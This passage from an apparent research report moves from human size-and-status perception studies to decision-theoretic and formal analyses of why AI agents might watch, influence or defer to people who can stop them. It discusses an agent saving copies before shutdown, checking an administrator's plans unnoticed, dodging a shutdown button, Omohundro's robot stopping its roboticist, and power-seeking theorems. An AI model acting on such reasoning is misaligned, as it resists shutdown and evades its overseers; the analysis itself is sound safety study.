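A person can also seem dangerous but easy to defeat. In *Gulliver's Politics*, Holbrook, López-Rodríguez and colleagues asked 406 Americans to imagine a Syrian refugee, and some suspected he might be a terrorist. People who were more confident that military force could defeat the jihadist group ISIS imagined a smaller and weaker man, although the correlation was only −0.16. Once the researchers accounted for this confidence, people's beliefs about the threat refugees posed were not significantly related to the size they imagined.

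This evidence suggests that the image represents how hard someone would be to beat, which is difficult to reconcile with Fessler's claim that a greater likelihood of attack also enlarges it. A hypothesis that allows so many influences on the image is hard to refute, because a larger image can be read as a sign of danger and a smaller one as a sign of confidence.

### Weak results and failed replications

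The weapons experiments are the strongest evidence for the hypothesis, because they had hundreds of participants and including a kitchen knife ruled out some obvious alternative explanations. The other experiments were much smaller. In the balance board experiment, the main analysis included only the 45 men who found the board challenging. As the researchers expected, the other 45 showed no effect. But across all 90 men, those who found the board harder did not show a larger effect. Fessler and Holbrook also acknowledge that being strapped to a chair is strange, and that anxiety may have influenced the students' answers.

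If the image compares the opponent with the observer, strong men should imagine weaker opponents. *Men's Physical Strength Moderates Conceptualizations of Prospective Foes In Two Disparate Societies* (Fessler, Holbrook and Gervais, 2014) reports this pattern among 35 students in California and 43 villagers in Fiji. A further experiment in Fiji replicated this result but not the original weapon effect, perhaps because it had less than a tenth as many participants as the American experiments. *Perceiving threat in others*, however, reports that the observer's own height and body mass index had no effect on how threatening other people looked. The paper suggests that pictures on a screen may not prompt people to compare themselves with the person they are judging in the way a real encounter would.

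The hypothesis has also found little support where the connection to danger is less direct. In *Possessing potential weapons (still) heightens anger perception*, Moser, Ellk and colleagues (2025) showed 476 Americans a man who enjoyed cooking, either holding a kitchen knife or pictured beside one. Participants thought he was about a third of a standard deviation angrier when he was holding it. They then saw a photograph of his friend, but those who had seen the man holding the knife did not imagine the friend as any larger or stronger. The study could have missed a small effect, which the researchers calculated would take 784 participants to detect reliably.

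Stereotypes that a group is violent should also make its members seem larger, and an earlier study had reported that Americans overestimated the size of Black men even when the bodies they saw were no different. *Top-down racial biases in size perception* (2025) reports two studies with 280 participants each, one repeating the earlier study and the other testing Israeli residents' judgments of Muslim Israelis. Neither found any overestimation. *Super-Size Me* (2022) found little support for a related claim, that people take larger products as a sign of higher status. The difference between small and large products was 1.49 standard deviations in the original experiment but 0.09 in a repeat with 415 people.

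The University of Michigan's newer *Sizing up the competition based on sensitivity to pain* also supports this. Across its three studies, nearly 1,000 people rated men as larger and stronger if a description said they were insensitive to pain. But Fessler co-led that research too. In his 2014 report, he counts 36 successful studies and does not say how many were unsuccessful, so large replications by independent groups would be especially useful.

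### Height where nobody is going to fight

Most human power doesn't depend on fighting. In *Bound to Lose*, Fessler and Holbrook distinguish dominance, which rests on force, from prestige, which rests on freely given respect, and from formal office. They argue that evolution usually modifies existing mechanisms instead of building new ones. People would therefore think about professors and managers partly with a mechanism that evolved for assessing fighters, so a chief executive would seem tall for much the same reason that a man with a knife does.

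A simpler explanation is that people have noticed that tall people tend to have higher status. They could then guess that a man is tall from hearing that he is a professor, without any special mental image. Fessler and colleagues cite experiments by Duguid and Goncalo that are harder to explain this way. When the experimenters made participants feel powerful, for example by giving them the role of manager, the participants overestimated their own height and chose taller avatars for themselves. People know roughly how tall they are, so they have little reason to infer it from a temporary role.

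In a study of the 2012 Dutch election, Knapen and colleagues recruited 2,011 people through a voting advice website and asked each of them to estimate the physique of one of six male party leaders. People judged a leader more formidable if he led their own party or if they thought his political skills were good. A general belief that important people are tall cannot explain the higher estimates for people's own leaders, because all six men led major parties. But some voters may have chosen a leader partly because he looked tall and strong, which could also produce this result.

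The researchers could match only 322 people's answers from before and after the election. In these answers, the winners did not seem to grow, although there was some evidence that the losers shrank.

Research reviewed by Knapen and colleagues also links height to real success. Taller people have higher incomes, more successful careers and more positions of authority. Taller candidates for US president have been no more likely to win, but they have received a larger share of the popular vote and have been more likely to be re-elected. The review doesn't report how large these relationships are.

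The correlations also don't prove that employers and voters favour tall people. Healthy, well-fed children grow taller and may also do better at school. Men are taller than women on average, and men's and women's pay differs for many reasons besides height. Tall people may also become more confident because of how others have treated them since childhood, which could help them at work. To measure how much height itself influences employers, researchers would need to compare candidates who differed only in height.

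A powerful body also has limited influence on people's judgments. In *Muscularity and combatives training experience in social judgments among police cadets*, a man's muscularity accounted for about 12% of the variation in how strong he seemed and 6% in how well people thought he could withstand blows. It had no detectable effect on how honest, law-abiding or friendly he seemed.

### Byrnes's proposed brain circuit

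These experiments don't explain why a boss's frown bothers people more than a neighbour's. Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, proposed a mechanism for this in 2024, and the latest version of his preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, appeared in May 2026. Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns from experience, including the cortex, and a part with innate reactions, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The innate part doesn't represent bosses or jobs, so it needs some way to respond to what the other part has learned.

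Suppose that an employee shows a report to her boss, Zoe, who frowns. In Byrnes's account, her brain reacts in roughly these steps:

1. Innate circuits detect a face or a voice and switch on a signal that means "I am thinking about a person". Learned associations can also switch it on, so the employee can react to the thought of Zoe when Zoe isn't there.
2. For a fraction of a second, the employee's brain stops attending to how her own body feels. Her idea of Zoe brings displeasure to mind, and because the person signal is on, the innate circuits treat this displeasure as Zoe's.
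3. Another signal represents whether Zoe is a friend or an enemy. A friend's displeasure feels bad, while an enemy's feels good.
4. Recognising Zoe causes a brief jump in arousal, the body's state of alertness. The size of the jump marks how much is at stake, and it makes the reaction to Zoe's displeasure stronger or weaker.

The reaction is roughly arousal times how friendly the relationship is, times how the other person seems to feel. If Zoe and a neighbour are both friendly (+1) and both displeased (−1), but Zoe causes arousal of 0.8 and the neighbour only 0.2, the employee's reaction is −0.8 to Zoe and −0.2 to the neighbour. Byrnes doesn't think the brain simply multiplies, because very high arousal can feel unpleasant by itself.

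*Neuroscience of human social instincts* uses the same circuit to explain why people want approval. Someone who makes eye contact with you is usually thinking about you, so if they seem pleased, they are often pleased about you. Byrnes used to believe that people mainly want approval from those they admire, but now thinks that the desire depends on how much seems to be at stake. For example, Byrnes's nine-year-old craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared about that of a four-year-old who idolised him.

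Byrnes attributes the jump in the employee's arousal partly to the innate reaction to tall people and partly to learning who matters. If conversations with Zoe are often stressful, the employee's brain learns to raise her arousal as soon as Zoe approaches, however short Zoe is.

The innate reaction corresponds to the inherited source, because evolution supplied it. It would make a researcher in the machine room alert to the tall guard. Learning who matters corresponds to the instrumental source, because it picks out people whose choices affect what the researcher cares about. If the administrator had twice stopped the researcher's job, the sound of her footsteps alone might cause the same alertness. Both processes feed one arousal signal, so the researcher could feel much the same about the guard and the administrator without knowing that the causes differed.

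The researcher's learned reaction only partly matches what instrumental reasons would produce. An agent with purely instrumental reasons would lose interest in the administrator as soon as it knew she had lost her access, whereas the researcher's reaction might last until enough uneventful meetings had weakened it.

Byrnes is confident about the division between learned and innate parts of the brain, but calls the specific social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best". One way to test them would be to trace where the brain's face-detecting circuits send their output and look for the person signal there. Byrnes also predicts, weakly and without having checked, that people with generally low arousal will tend to care more about status relative to compassion.

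Arousal is easier to study, because changes in pupil size follow it within about a second. Experimenters could introduce participants to a tall stranger with no power over them and a short stranger who decides their pay. If Byrnes is right, the tall stranger should cause a jump in arousal at first sight, and the short one should cause a similar jump once participants learn about the pay. If the strangers then swapped roles, the reaction to pay should move to the tall stranger, while the reaction to height should stay the same. The swap would separate the two influences but would not prove that the reaction to height is innate, since adults have had years to learn about tall people.

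The same experiment could test whether higher arousal strengthens the response to other people's feelings. Participants whose pupils widened more on meeting a stranger should react more strongly when that stranger smiled or frowned at them. If they didn't, the fourth step of the circuit would probably be wrong, even if both height and power over payment raised arousal.

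## Why agents with many different goals have reason to watch the powerful

In Byrnes's account, the researcher's alertness around the administrator reflects how much is at stake in dealing with her. An AI agent doesn't need that feeling to single her out. If it can estimate what she might do and how that would affect its job, it has a reason, under ordinary decision theory, to learn her plans. Agents with very different goals would share this reason, even if they felt no fear and had no wish to dominate anyone.

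### What it is worth to know someone's plans

The value of information is how much learning something before choosing improves the expected outcome. The engineer Ronald Howard explained how to calculate it in a 1966 paper, which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. Claude Shannon's theory of communication already measured information, but only by the probabilities of different messages. If you were equally likely to lose your savings and to eat whale steak tonight, news of either event would contain the same amount of information by Shannon's measure. Howard wanted a measure that also included what the news would be worth to someone making a decision.

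Suppose the administrator will stop the agent's job with probability 0.2, which would lose 100 units of work. The agent can save a copy beforehand, which costs 5 and cuts the loss to 10. Its average costs are:

- 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 7 if it always saves a copy
- 0.2 × 100 = 20 if it never does
- 0.2 × (5 + 10) = 3 if it saves a copy only when it knows that she is about to stop the job

An agent that doesn't know her plans should always save and so loses 7, while one that knows them loses 3. Knowing her plans is therefore worth 4 to the first agent, which should look up her schedule if it would lose less than 4 by doing so.

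In general, let *u*(*a*, *s*) be the value to the agent of taking action *a* when the other party does *s*, and let E stand for the average over everything the other party might do. Then:

value of information = E[max over *a* of *u*(*a*, *s*)] − max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *s*)]

The agent chooses after learning *s* in the first term and before learning it in the second. The difference can't be negative, because an agent that knows *s* can still do whatever it would have done without knowing it.

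Now suppose the guard has a little power. There is a 0.2 chance that he will object to the noise, and an objection would briefly interrupt the job, reducing the agent's payoff by 1. Saving a copy would reduce the payoff by 5, more than the copy could recover, so the agent would do nothing about the guard even if it knew his plans, and knowing them is therefore worth nothing to it.

Howard's own example was also about other people's choices. A company is bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. Its cost of doing the work could be anything from 0 to 1, and its rivals' lowest bid anything from 0 to 2, with all values in each range equally likely. With no further information, the company should bid 1.25, for an expected profit of about 0.28. Learning its own cost in advance would raise the expected profit by only 0.01, while learning the rivals' lowest bid would double it.

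Knowing the lowest rival bid is worth 27 times as much to the company as knowing its own cost, although the range of possible bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs. Howard explains that the company can do more with knowledge of the bid. If it knows the lowest rival bid, it can bid just below that or stay out, whereas knowing its own cost doesn't tell it whether it will win. Howard joked that this demonstrated the payoff from industrial espionage, and the calculation does give the company a reason to learn the bid but no reason to do so honestly.

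### When power earns no attention

The administrator's power over the job is not enough to make her plans worth knowing. Small changes to the example reduce their value to nothing:

| Change to the example | Lowest average cost without knowing her plans | Lowest average cost when knowing them | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| The agent has no way to save a copy | 20 | 20 | 0 |
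| Saving a copy is free | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| She is certain to stop the job | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| She is certain to leave it running | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent no longer needs the result | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent has reason to watch a person who can stop its work only if her choice affects something the agent is trying to achieve, the agent is unsure what she will choose, and learning her choice could change what it does. The last condition fails if the agent can't save its work, because knowing about the stop in advance wouldn't reduce the loss. It also fails if saving takes no time or resources, because the agent would save anyway.

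The value of watching her rises and then falls as the danger grows. If *p* is the chance that she will stop the job, knowing her plans is worth 85*p* when *p* is below 1/18, or about 5.6%, and 5(1 − *p*) when it is above that. The value peaks at about 4.7, where saving and not saving are equally good bets. It drops to 2.5 when she stops half of all jobs and to 0.5 when she stops 90% of them, because the agent would then save a copy anyway, and knowing her plans would only spare it the occasional unnecessary save. An agent with purely instrumental reasons may therefore watch an administrator who seldom stops jobs more closely than one who usually does, while someone going by a sense of threat would probably do the reverse.

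These figures assume perfect knowledge of her plans, and Howard treats the value of such knowledge as an upper limit on what any investigation could be worth. Less reliable sources can be worth much less. If a colleague's tips are right 90% of the time, whether or not she will stop the job, one tip is worth 1.9. If they are right 80% of the time, a tip is worth nothing, because the agent would save a copy whatever it heard. Even after a reassuring tip, the chance of a stop would be 5.9%, just high enough to justify saving. The same limit applies to an agent that uses easily observed cues in place of direct knowledge.

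Looking can also leave the agent worse off. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, points out that the standard model assumes that agents are not transparent to one another. If the administrator noticed the agent going through her schedule and became suspicious, the chance of a stop might rise from 0.2 to 0.5. Even with perfect knowledge of her plans, the agent would then lose 7.5 on average, more than the 7 it would have lost by saving a copy and leaving her schedule alone. It could avoid this extra loss by looking without her noticing, so developers have good reason to keep records of what their agents look up.

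Even when information would help, another option may help more. The GreaterWrong wiki entry *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of someone who could reach San Francisco on a $20,000 plane ticket but could also get there for $400. Similarly, the agent might run its job on two servers under different administrators from the start. If this meant a loss of 2 and removed the risk entirely, the agent would do better than an informed agent, which loses 3, and it could ignore both administrators. Bostrom also notes that an agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. If scheduling software warned the agent before every stop, the agent would not need to watch anyone.

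### Helpers and shared means

The same reasoning applies to people who can help. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that a technician will lend the agent a spare server this week. The server would let the agent do 50 units of extra work, but only if it has already prepared a batch of tasks, which takes 10 units of work. Always preparing gains the agent 5 units on average, and never preparing gains it 0. If it knew the technician's plans, it could prepare only when the server was coming and gain 12 on average. Knowing her plans is therefore worth 7 units, more than knowing the administrator's, even though she poses no threat.

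This differs substantially from formidability, which concerns only the ability to inflict harm. An agent that followed the calculation would be as interested in a possible gain of 50 as in a possible loss of 50, if it could prepare equally well for either.

The agent's goal affects only the size of the gains and losses in the calculation. An agent that models proteins and an agent that forecasts sales would put different values on a lost job, but if both run on the administrator's servers, both have reason to learn when she plans to shut them down. They also have reason to follow the plans of whoever pays for their computing or can revoke their access. A chemist who might correct an error in the protein data matters only to the first agent. Agents with unrelated goals should therefore tend to watch the same people when those people control something they all need.

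### Omohundro's chess robot and Bostrom's thesis

The modern version of this argument began as a warning that AI systems with harmless goals could do harm. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) uses the example of a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. The robot can't win any games after someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent that. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), Omohundro said that it didn't matter whether such a system used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

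Other people play a larger part in a later version, *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013). If the robot believes that a roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently. It also has reasons to detect deception, to gather information by trading, spying or using better sensors, and to obtain other people's resources by any means from trade to murder. The roboticist matters to the robot because they can unplug it, so a frail roboticist would matter as much as a burly one, except that a burly one might be harder to stop.

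Some of these conclusions need stronger assumptions than others. The robot gains from knowing the roboticist's plans as long as they are uncertain, affect its chess and leave it some useful response. It gains from killing the roboticist only if nothing else it values outweighs the extra games. Omohundro gives the robot a goal that doesn't count murder as bad, and recommends building real systems with goals that take other people into account. An agent with such goals could keep track of the administrator's plans and do nothing more. Thorstad's objection, that a useful means may conflict with other things an agent values, is therefore much stronger against violence than against reading a maintenance schedule.

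Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", by which he means tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom thinks the word is misleading because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. A similar example on GreaterWrong is air passengers, who bought tickets because they wanted to go somewhere, not because they enjoy buying tickets.

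Humans have curiosity, a drive for information that is separate from their other goals. GreaterWrong contrasts it with an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips and would calculate how many extra paperclips each fact might bring. Human attention can work like curiosity. A person may stay alert around a tall guard even when nothing depends on him, just as someone may enjoy a useless fact.

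Bostrom suggests that we could predict what a very intelligent AI would do from the goals its designers gave it, from human motives it inherited, or from means that would serve almost any goal. The last two closely resemble this report's inherited heuristics and instrumental reasons, although his example of inheritance is a digital copy of a human brain rather than a model trained on human text. The third method applies even to an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on a particular island.

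Bostrom's discussion is less helpful on how to deal with other powerful agents, because much of it concerns a single AI with no serious rivals. He says that an AI that might have rivals faces strategic complications that nobody yet fully understands. The machine-room example also leaves out these complications, because it treats the administrator's plans as fixed. She might change her plans if she learned that the agent had prepared for a stop, and the agent might anticipate that.

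An argument about reasons also doesn't prove that a trained system will act on them. But a system can learn to behave as if it had worked out those reasons without doing so. If an agent loses less work in training whenever it happens to check the maintenance schedule, reinforcement learning could make checking a habit.

### Finding the value of information in a diagram

The machine-room example needed exact numbers, which developers seldom have. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how much they can conclude from cause and effect alone. It uses causal influence diagrams, in which points represent the agent's decision, its utility (what it is trying to maximise) and other features of the situation. Arrows run from causes to effects. An arrow from a feature into the decision means that the agent knows about that feature when it chooses.

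In a diagram of the machine room, one chain of arrows runs from the administrator's plan to whether the job stops, and from there to the value of the agent's work. Another arrow runs to that value from the agent's decision about saving a copy. The test for whether her plan could be worth knowing has three steps:

1. Draw an extra arrow from her plan to the agent's decision, as if the agent knew the plan.
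2. Keep only those parts of the agent's utility that its decision can affect.
3. Take the agent's decision and everything else it knows as given, and check whether the plan could still provide information about that utility.

If the plan fails the test, the agent gains nothing from knowing it, whatever the numbers are. Earlier researchers had proved this. Everitt and colleagues proved the converse, that if the plan passes, the agent gains from knowing it for at least one set of numbers. So no test that uses only the diagram can do better.

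Two of the failures in the table appear as missing arrows in the diagram. If the agent can't save a copy, its decision has no effect on the value of its work. If it no longer needs the result, stopping the job has no effect on its utility. The arrows don't change if saving a copy takes no resources or the administrator is perfectly predictable, so the diagram can show only that the agent might benefit from knowing her plan. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of different incentives. It also covers only one decision at a time and requires the causal relationships to be known.

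The diagrams also help identify which facts about a powerful person matter. Suppose the agent can see that the administrator has already queued a stop command. If her mood, title and height could affect the job only through that command, the agent gains nothing useful by also knowing them. If the agent cannot see the queue, her title might still help it judge whether she can issue such a command.

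### Watching, influencing and deferring

The same diagrams can show when an agent might gain from influencing someone as well as watching her. Suppose the agent can also send the administrator messages that affect whether she stops the job. A path now runs from the agent's decision through her choice to the value of its work. This can give the agent a reason to influence her choice, which Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive. In their example, a system that recommends posts might show people polarising material because this makes their clicks easier to predict.

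Their remedy is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, so the system gains nothing by changing the user's opinions. Developers might similarly score the agent as if the administrator had carried out her original plan, so it would gain nothing by talking her out of a stop. But they would need a good estimate of that plan, and the agent might still gain from knowing it.

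Everitt and colleagues also note that designers may want a system to have an incentive to respond to a shutdown button, so that it switches off on request. But in their formal sense, responding means only that the agent's best decision depends on the button's state. An agent that moved its work to another machine whenever someone reached for the button would also count as responding.

Deference therefore needs a separate justification. Suppose the administrator recommends a statistical method that would make the agent's results worse by 8, and disagreeing with her would raise the chance that the agent is stopped from 0.2 to 0.3. If the agent can save a copy, disagreeing raises its expected loss by only 1, from 7 to 8, so it should keep the better method. If it can't, disagreeing raises its expected loss by 10, from 20 to 30, so it loses less by giving in, even though she is wrong.

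Instrumental reasons can thus make an agent defer to a powerful person, but only while deferring is its best option. Bostrom warns against relying on such reasons for safety, because an AI that cooperates for these reasons could turn against people once its situation changed. In the machine room, the change could be as small as gaining permission to save files.

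## What formal results and simulations say about other agents' power

In the machine room example, the agent's options mattered as much as its goal, because being able to save files changed whether it should look up the administrator's plans and whether it should give in to her. Several researchers have studied options more generally by asking which situations leave an agent well placed to pursue whatever goal it might have. Most of their mathematics concerns an agent's own power, so conclusions about the power of others require further steps.

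### Power as an average over many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They model the world as a set of states. A goal is a reward function *R*, which gives each state a number that the agent collects whenever it is there. Later rewards count for less. A reward *t* steps away counts for γ^*t* of its full value, where γ is between 0 and 1, so an agent with γ close to 1 is far-sighted. The power of being in state *s* is:

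POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*V* is the total discounted reward the agent would collect from *s* onwards if it followed the best plan for its goal, and E is the average over all the goals it might have. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and can't change that. The fraction in front turns the total into a kind of average reward per step.

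Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others. An agent that has been switched off stays in one state forever, so its POWER is the average reward of a single state, 1/2. A running agent that can settle in either of two states will choose the better one, so its POWER is the average of the larger of two rewards, 2/3. With three states to choose from, its POWER would be 3/4. Options that the agent can only partly use add less. If a far-sighted agent could visit the second of two states only every other step, its POWER would be about 0.58.

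These figures depend on which goals the average includes. If the only possible goal were to be switched off, the switched-off state would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore prove a result that doesn't depend on one particular set of goals. Suppose an agent can end up switched off, doing job A or doing job B, and can reach the jobs only by staying on. If its goal gives a reward of 1 to being off and 0 to either job, it should switch off. But the 1 could be assigned to any of the three outcomes, and in two of those cases the agent should stay on.

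In general, if the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another, and the agent can't reach either set in any other way, then at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the first action as favour the second. A further theorem implies that agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time tend to avoid a shutdown state they can never leave. In Pac-Man, for example, getting caught by a ghost leads to one final screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other states within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even if they are unrelated to the game's usual score.

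The proofs assume a finite number of states, an environment with suitable symmetries, and an agent that sees the whole current state and always finds the best plan. "Most" means most rearrangements, each counted equally regardless of how likely developers are to choose that goal. Turner and colleagues also describe an environment where going to the state with the most POWER would be a detour for most reward functions. This can happen because POWER is an average across goals, and large gains for a minority of goals can raise it.

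### From an agent's own power to someone else's

This model has only one agent. The administrator can appear in it only as part of the environment, like a power cut that happens with a certain probability. The theorem can imply that the agent would do better to stay on, but it assigns no power to the administrator. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, but acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand when or why.

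The agent in the model also has no reason to gather information, because it already sees everything in the current state and knows the odds of what will happen next. A theorem about attention to others would need an agent that is unsure what someone else will do and can find out more.

It would also need a measure of the other person's power over the agent. A simple measure could compare the agent's POWER under each of her choices. If the administrator leaves the agent running, it can settle in either of two states and has a POWER of 2/3. If she stops it, its POWER falls to 1/2. Averaged over all the goals the agent might have, her choice makes a difference of 1/6, while the guard's makes a difference of 0. This measure resembles causal power, but for an observer whose goal is unknown. As with causal power, a large difference would not by itself make her worth watching.

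### A human and an AI in a maze

Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, and Simon Suo extended POWER to two agents in a series of posts published in 2022. Their agents, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI, move around small grids. The human agent first learns the best way to behave for each of many reward functions, while the AI moves at random. Harris and Suo then freeze the human's behaviour and let the AI learn the best response to it. They assume that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that human behaviour would be effectively fixed while it learned.

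The researchers then calculate both agents' POWER for every pair of positions. They use the correlation between the agents' rewards to measure how well their final goals agree, and the correlation between their POWER to measure how well their instrumental goals agree. Instrumental goals agree when the positions that improve one agent's prospects also improve the other's.

When both agents had the same goal, the correlation between their rewards and the correlation between their POWER were both 1. On a nine-cell grid, the human had slightly more POWER when the AI was in the centre and the human in a corner (0.921) than when their positions were swapped (0.914), because the AI could make better use of the centre for their shared goal. When their goals were unrelated, the correlation between their POWER fell to about −0.5, so the human tended to be worse off when the AI had more options. The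 correlation between their POWER reached 0 when the correlation between their rewards was about 0.2.

Harris and Suo also tested agents with unrelated goals in a maze of 31 cells. In some tests the agents could pass through each other, and in others they could not share a cell. The correlations between their POWER were:

| Agents | Can pass through each other | Cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
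| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Making the agents solid reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents because both preferred not to stand next to each other, where they would be in each other's way. It increased the conflict between far-sighted ones. The maze has a dead-end corridor, and the far-sighted AI had the most POWER when it was close enough to trap the human there, while the human had much less. This pattern appeared suddenly once γ rose above about 0.9. The AI valued being able to block the corridor more than blocking it, since standing in the entrance would also limit its own movements.

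Of these experiments, the corridor comes closest to showing why an AI would care where a person is. When the agents could pass through each other, the AI's POWER hardly depended on the human's position, although the human's POWER depended a lot on the AI's position. The AI had learned exactly how the human would behave and could work around it. Where the human's position did matter to the AI, it was because the human was vulnerable. An AI may therefore have reasons to watch people it can control, in addition to those with power over it.

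The finding that agents with unrelated goals compete by default is less general than it sounds, because each reward in these experiments depends on the positions of both agents. When the AI moves, the human faces a new set of rewards, even though their goals are statistically unrelated. If each agent's reward depended only on its own position and they could pass through each other, neither would affect the other, and the correlation in POWER would be 0. Harris and Suo describe their results as examples rather than a systematic study. The frozen human also can't learn to avoid the corridor, whereas a real person would.

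### When two agents cannot affect each other

Turner has described an extreme case in which an AI has no reason to compete with people. People give the AI its goal and place it in one half of a universe while they stay in the other, and after that neither half can affect the other. The AI might still gather all the resources in its own half, and its goal might still be terrible. But if it chooses actions for their effects, it gains nothing by seeking power over people, because it can't change how much their actions add to its results.

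Turner uses the example to show that the danger from power-seeking depends on the environment as well as the AI's goal. An AI's instrumental reasons to pay attention to people also depend on both. The AI in the other half would gain nothing from knowing people's plans, however much power they had over their own half. Similarly, an agent in a data centre would have no instrumental reason to pay attention to an administrator whose commands affect only machines that the agent never uses.

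Suppose the connection is one-way, so that people can switch off the AI's half, and the AI can detect their preparations but can't affect the people. The AI would have a reason to watch them if it could finish its most urgent work before the shutdown, but it couldn't reduce their power. Evidence that an agent monitors its administrator therefore doesn't show that it could gain by disempowering her.

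### Power that cannot be ranked

Tarsney avoids some of the assumptions in Turner and colleagues' theorem by treating an agent's options as a set of lotteries, each assigning a probability to every possible outcome. Under the simplest definition, an agent gains power when it keeps all its existing lotteries and gains new ones. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose a position that gives it more power. If the new lotteries extend the old set in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose that position. Two further definitions allow relabelled outcomes, as Turner and colleagues' theorem does, and give weaker results.

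Free information fits this framework well, because learning the administrator's plans never removes an option and may add some. The case for attention is therefore stronger than the case for many other forms of power-seeking, which usually involve giving something up. In practice, though, gathering information usually takes some time or resources.

Most choices also involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. The proof compares two positions. With ten possible outcomes, they are:

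- The agent can rule out any one outcome. The other nine then have a probability of 1/9 each.
- The agent can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. It then has a probability of 3/12, and the others have 1/12 each.

An agent that is happy with every outcome except one would rather rule that outcome out, which raises its chance of success from 11/12 to 1. An agent that wants only one outcome would rather make that outcome more likely, which raises its chance of success from 1/9 to 1/4. Predicting which position an agent would choose therefore requires knowing something about its goals.

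The same problem arises when the powers belong to other people. Suppose one manager can rule out any one of ten results, and another can make any one result three times as likely as each of the rest. The first manager's choice matters more to an agent trying to avoid a single disaster, while the second's matters more to an agent hoping for a single breakthrough. So agents with different goals would not always agree on whom to watch. They are more likely to agree about someone who can bring about almost any result. Tarsney similarly argues that instrumental convergence is a better guide to an agent's behaviour when the agent itself has a realistic chance of nearly absolute power.

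Tarsney leaves open when seeking power means taking it from others. If friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that they would accept any topping someone suggested, each has complete power over the pizza, and nobody has to lose power for another to have it. But if they want different toppings and won't give way, one friend can be sure of getting their choice only if the others can't prevent it. A theory of disempowerment would have to identify which real situations are like the second case. The case for watching others doesn't depend on the answer, since even cooperative friends may want to know who is about to place the order.

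### From useful to pursued

Thorstad's distinction between what would help an agent and what it will pursue applies to these theorems too. Thorstad is mainly concerned with the claim that many AI agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is much stronger than Turner and colleagues' theorem about an agent keeping its options open. An agent could keep its options open to help people, save whales or drink green tea, and it might have more options if people still had power.

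Thorstad also questions the method of counting states. Suppose developers replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either this gives developers an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sensible agent would see that the Dreamland states are much alike and that their number doesn't matter. In the second case, it is hard to see why shutdown being only one state should be much evidence about whether an agent will avoid it.

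A related objection is that the number of rearranged goals favouring an outcome doesn't show how likely that outcome is. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would produce a robber, but that doesn't make Thorstad likely to become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list would create more rearrangements that favour crime without making crime more likely. Similarly, training may make some goals far more probable than others. Turner and colleagues accept that developers try to choose good goals, but warn that goals that avoid harmful power-seeking may be hard to specify.

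These objections weaken the narrower claim about attention much less. An agent's actual goal of finishing a protein model gives it a reason to learn when its server will stop, so we don't need to count the goals it might have had. Adding a Dreamland would not change this unless the agent preferred counting sheep to modelling proteins. Its other values might rule out reading the administrator's private messages, but probably not checking a published maintenance schedule.

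Theorems about ideal agents can't show what a trained agent will do, because a trained agent might never discover that the schedule is useful, or its training might discourage it from looking.

### What agents learn without human examples

Agents that learn without human text or recorded games to copy can show whether reward alone makes them attend to others. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained groups of six agents to play Chicken, which has the same structure as the Hawk-Dove game. Each round paired the agents at random. An agent that played Hawk against a Dove got 5 points, and the Dove lost 2. Two Doves got 0 each, and two Hawks lost 10 each. Each agent could see only its opponent's identity number.

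In each of 300 groups, the agents learned whom to yield to and settled into a stable hierarchy, in which one member of each pair usually played Hawk and the other usually played Dove. The groups produced 248 different hierarchies. All the agents had equal abilities, so their ranks were arbitrary, like the conventions that Maynard Smith and Parker described. The hierarchies became weaker when the researchers sometimes replaced the opponent's number with a random one, and weaker still when they did so more often.

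The payoffs explain why recognising opponents helps. Consider an agent that dominates three others and yields to two. If it knows which one it is facing, it averages (3 × 5 − 2 × 2)/5 = 2.2 points a round. If it doesn't, its best choice is always to play Dove, which averages −0.8, so knowing the opponent's identity adds 3 points a round. It adds nothing for the top-ranked agent, which always plays Hawk, or the bottom-ranked one, which always plays Dove.

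Newcomers could also learn a hierarchy from its existing members. Rachum and colleagues placed two experienced agents in a group with four untrained ones, which took over the identity numbers of the agents they replaced. In the median case, the relationships that developed among the newcomers matched 80% of those in the original group, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Deference to particular individuals can therefore arise and spread without human examples, fear or any difference in strength. But the agents could see only an identity number, so the experiment doesn't show that they would choose to watch a dominant opponent over a weak one.

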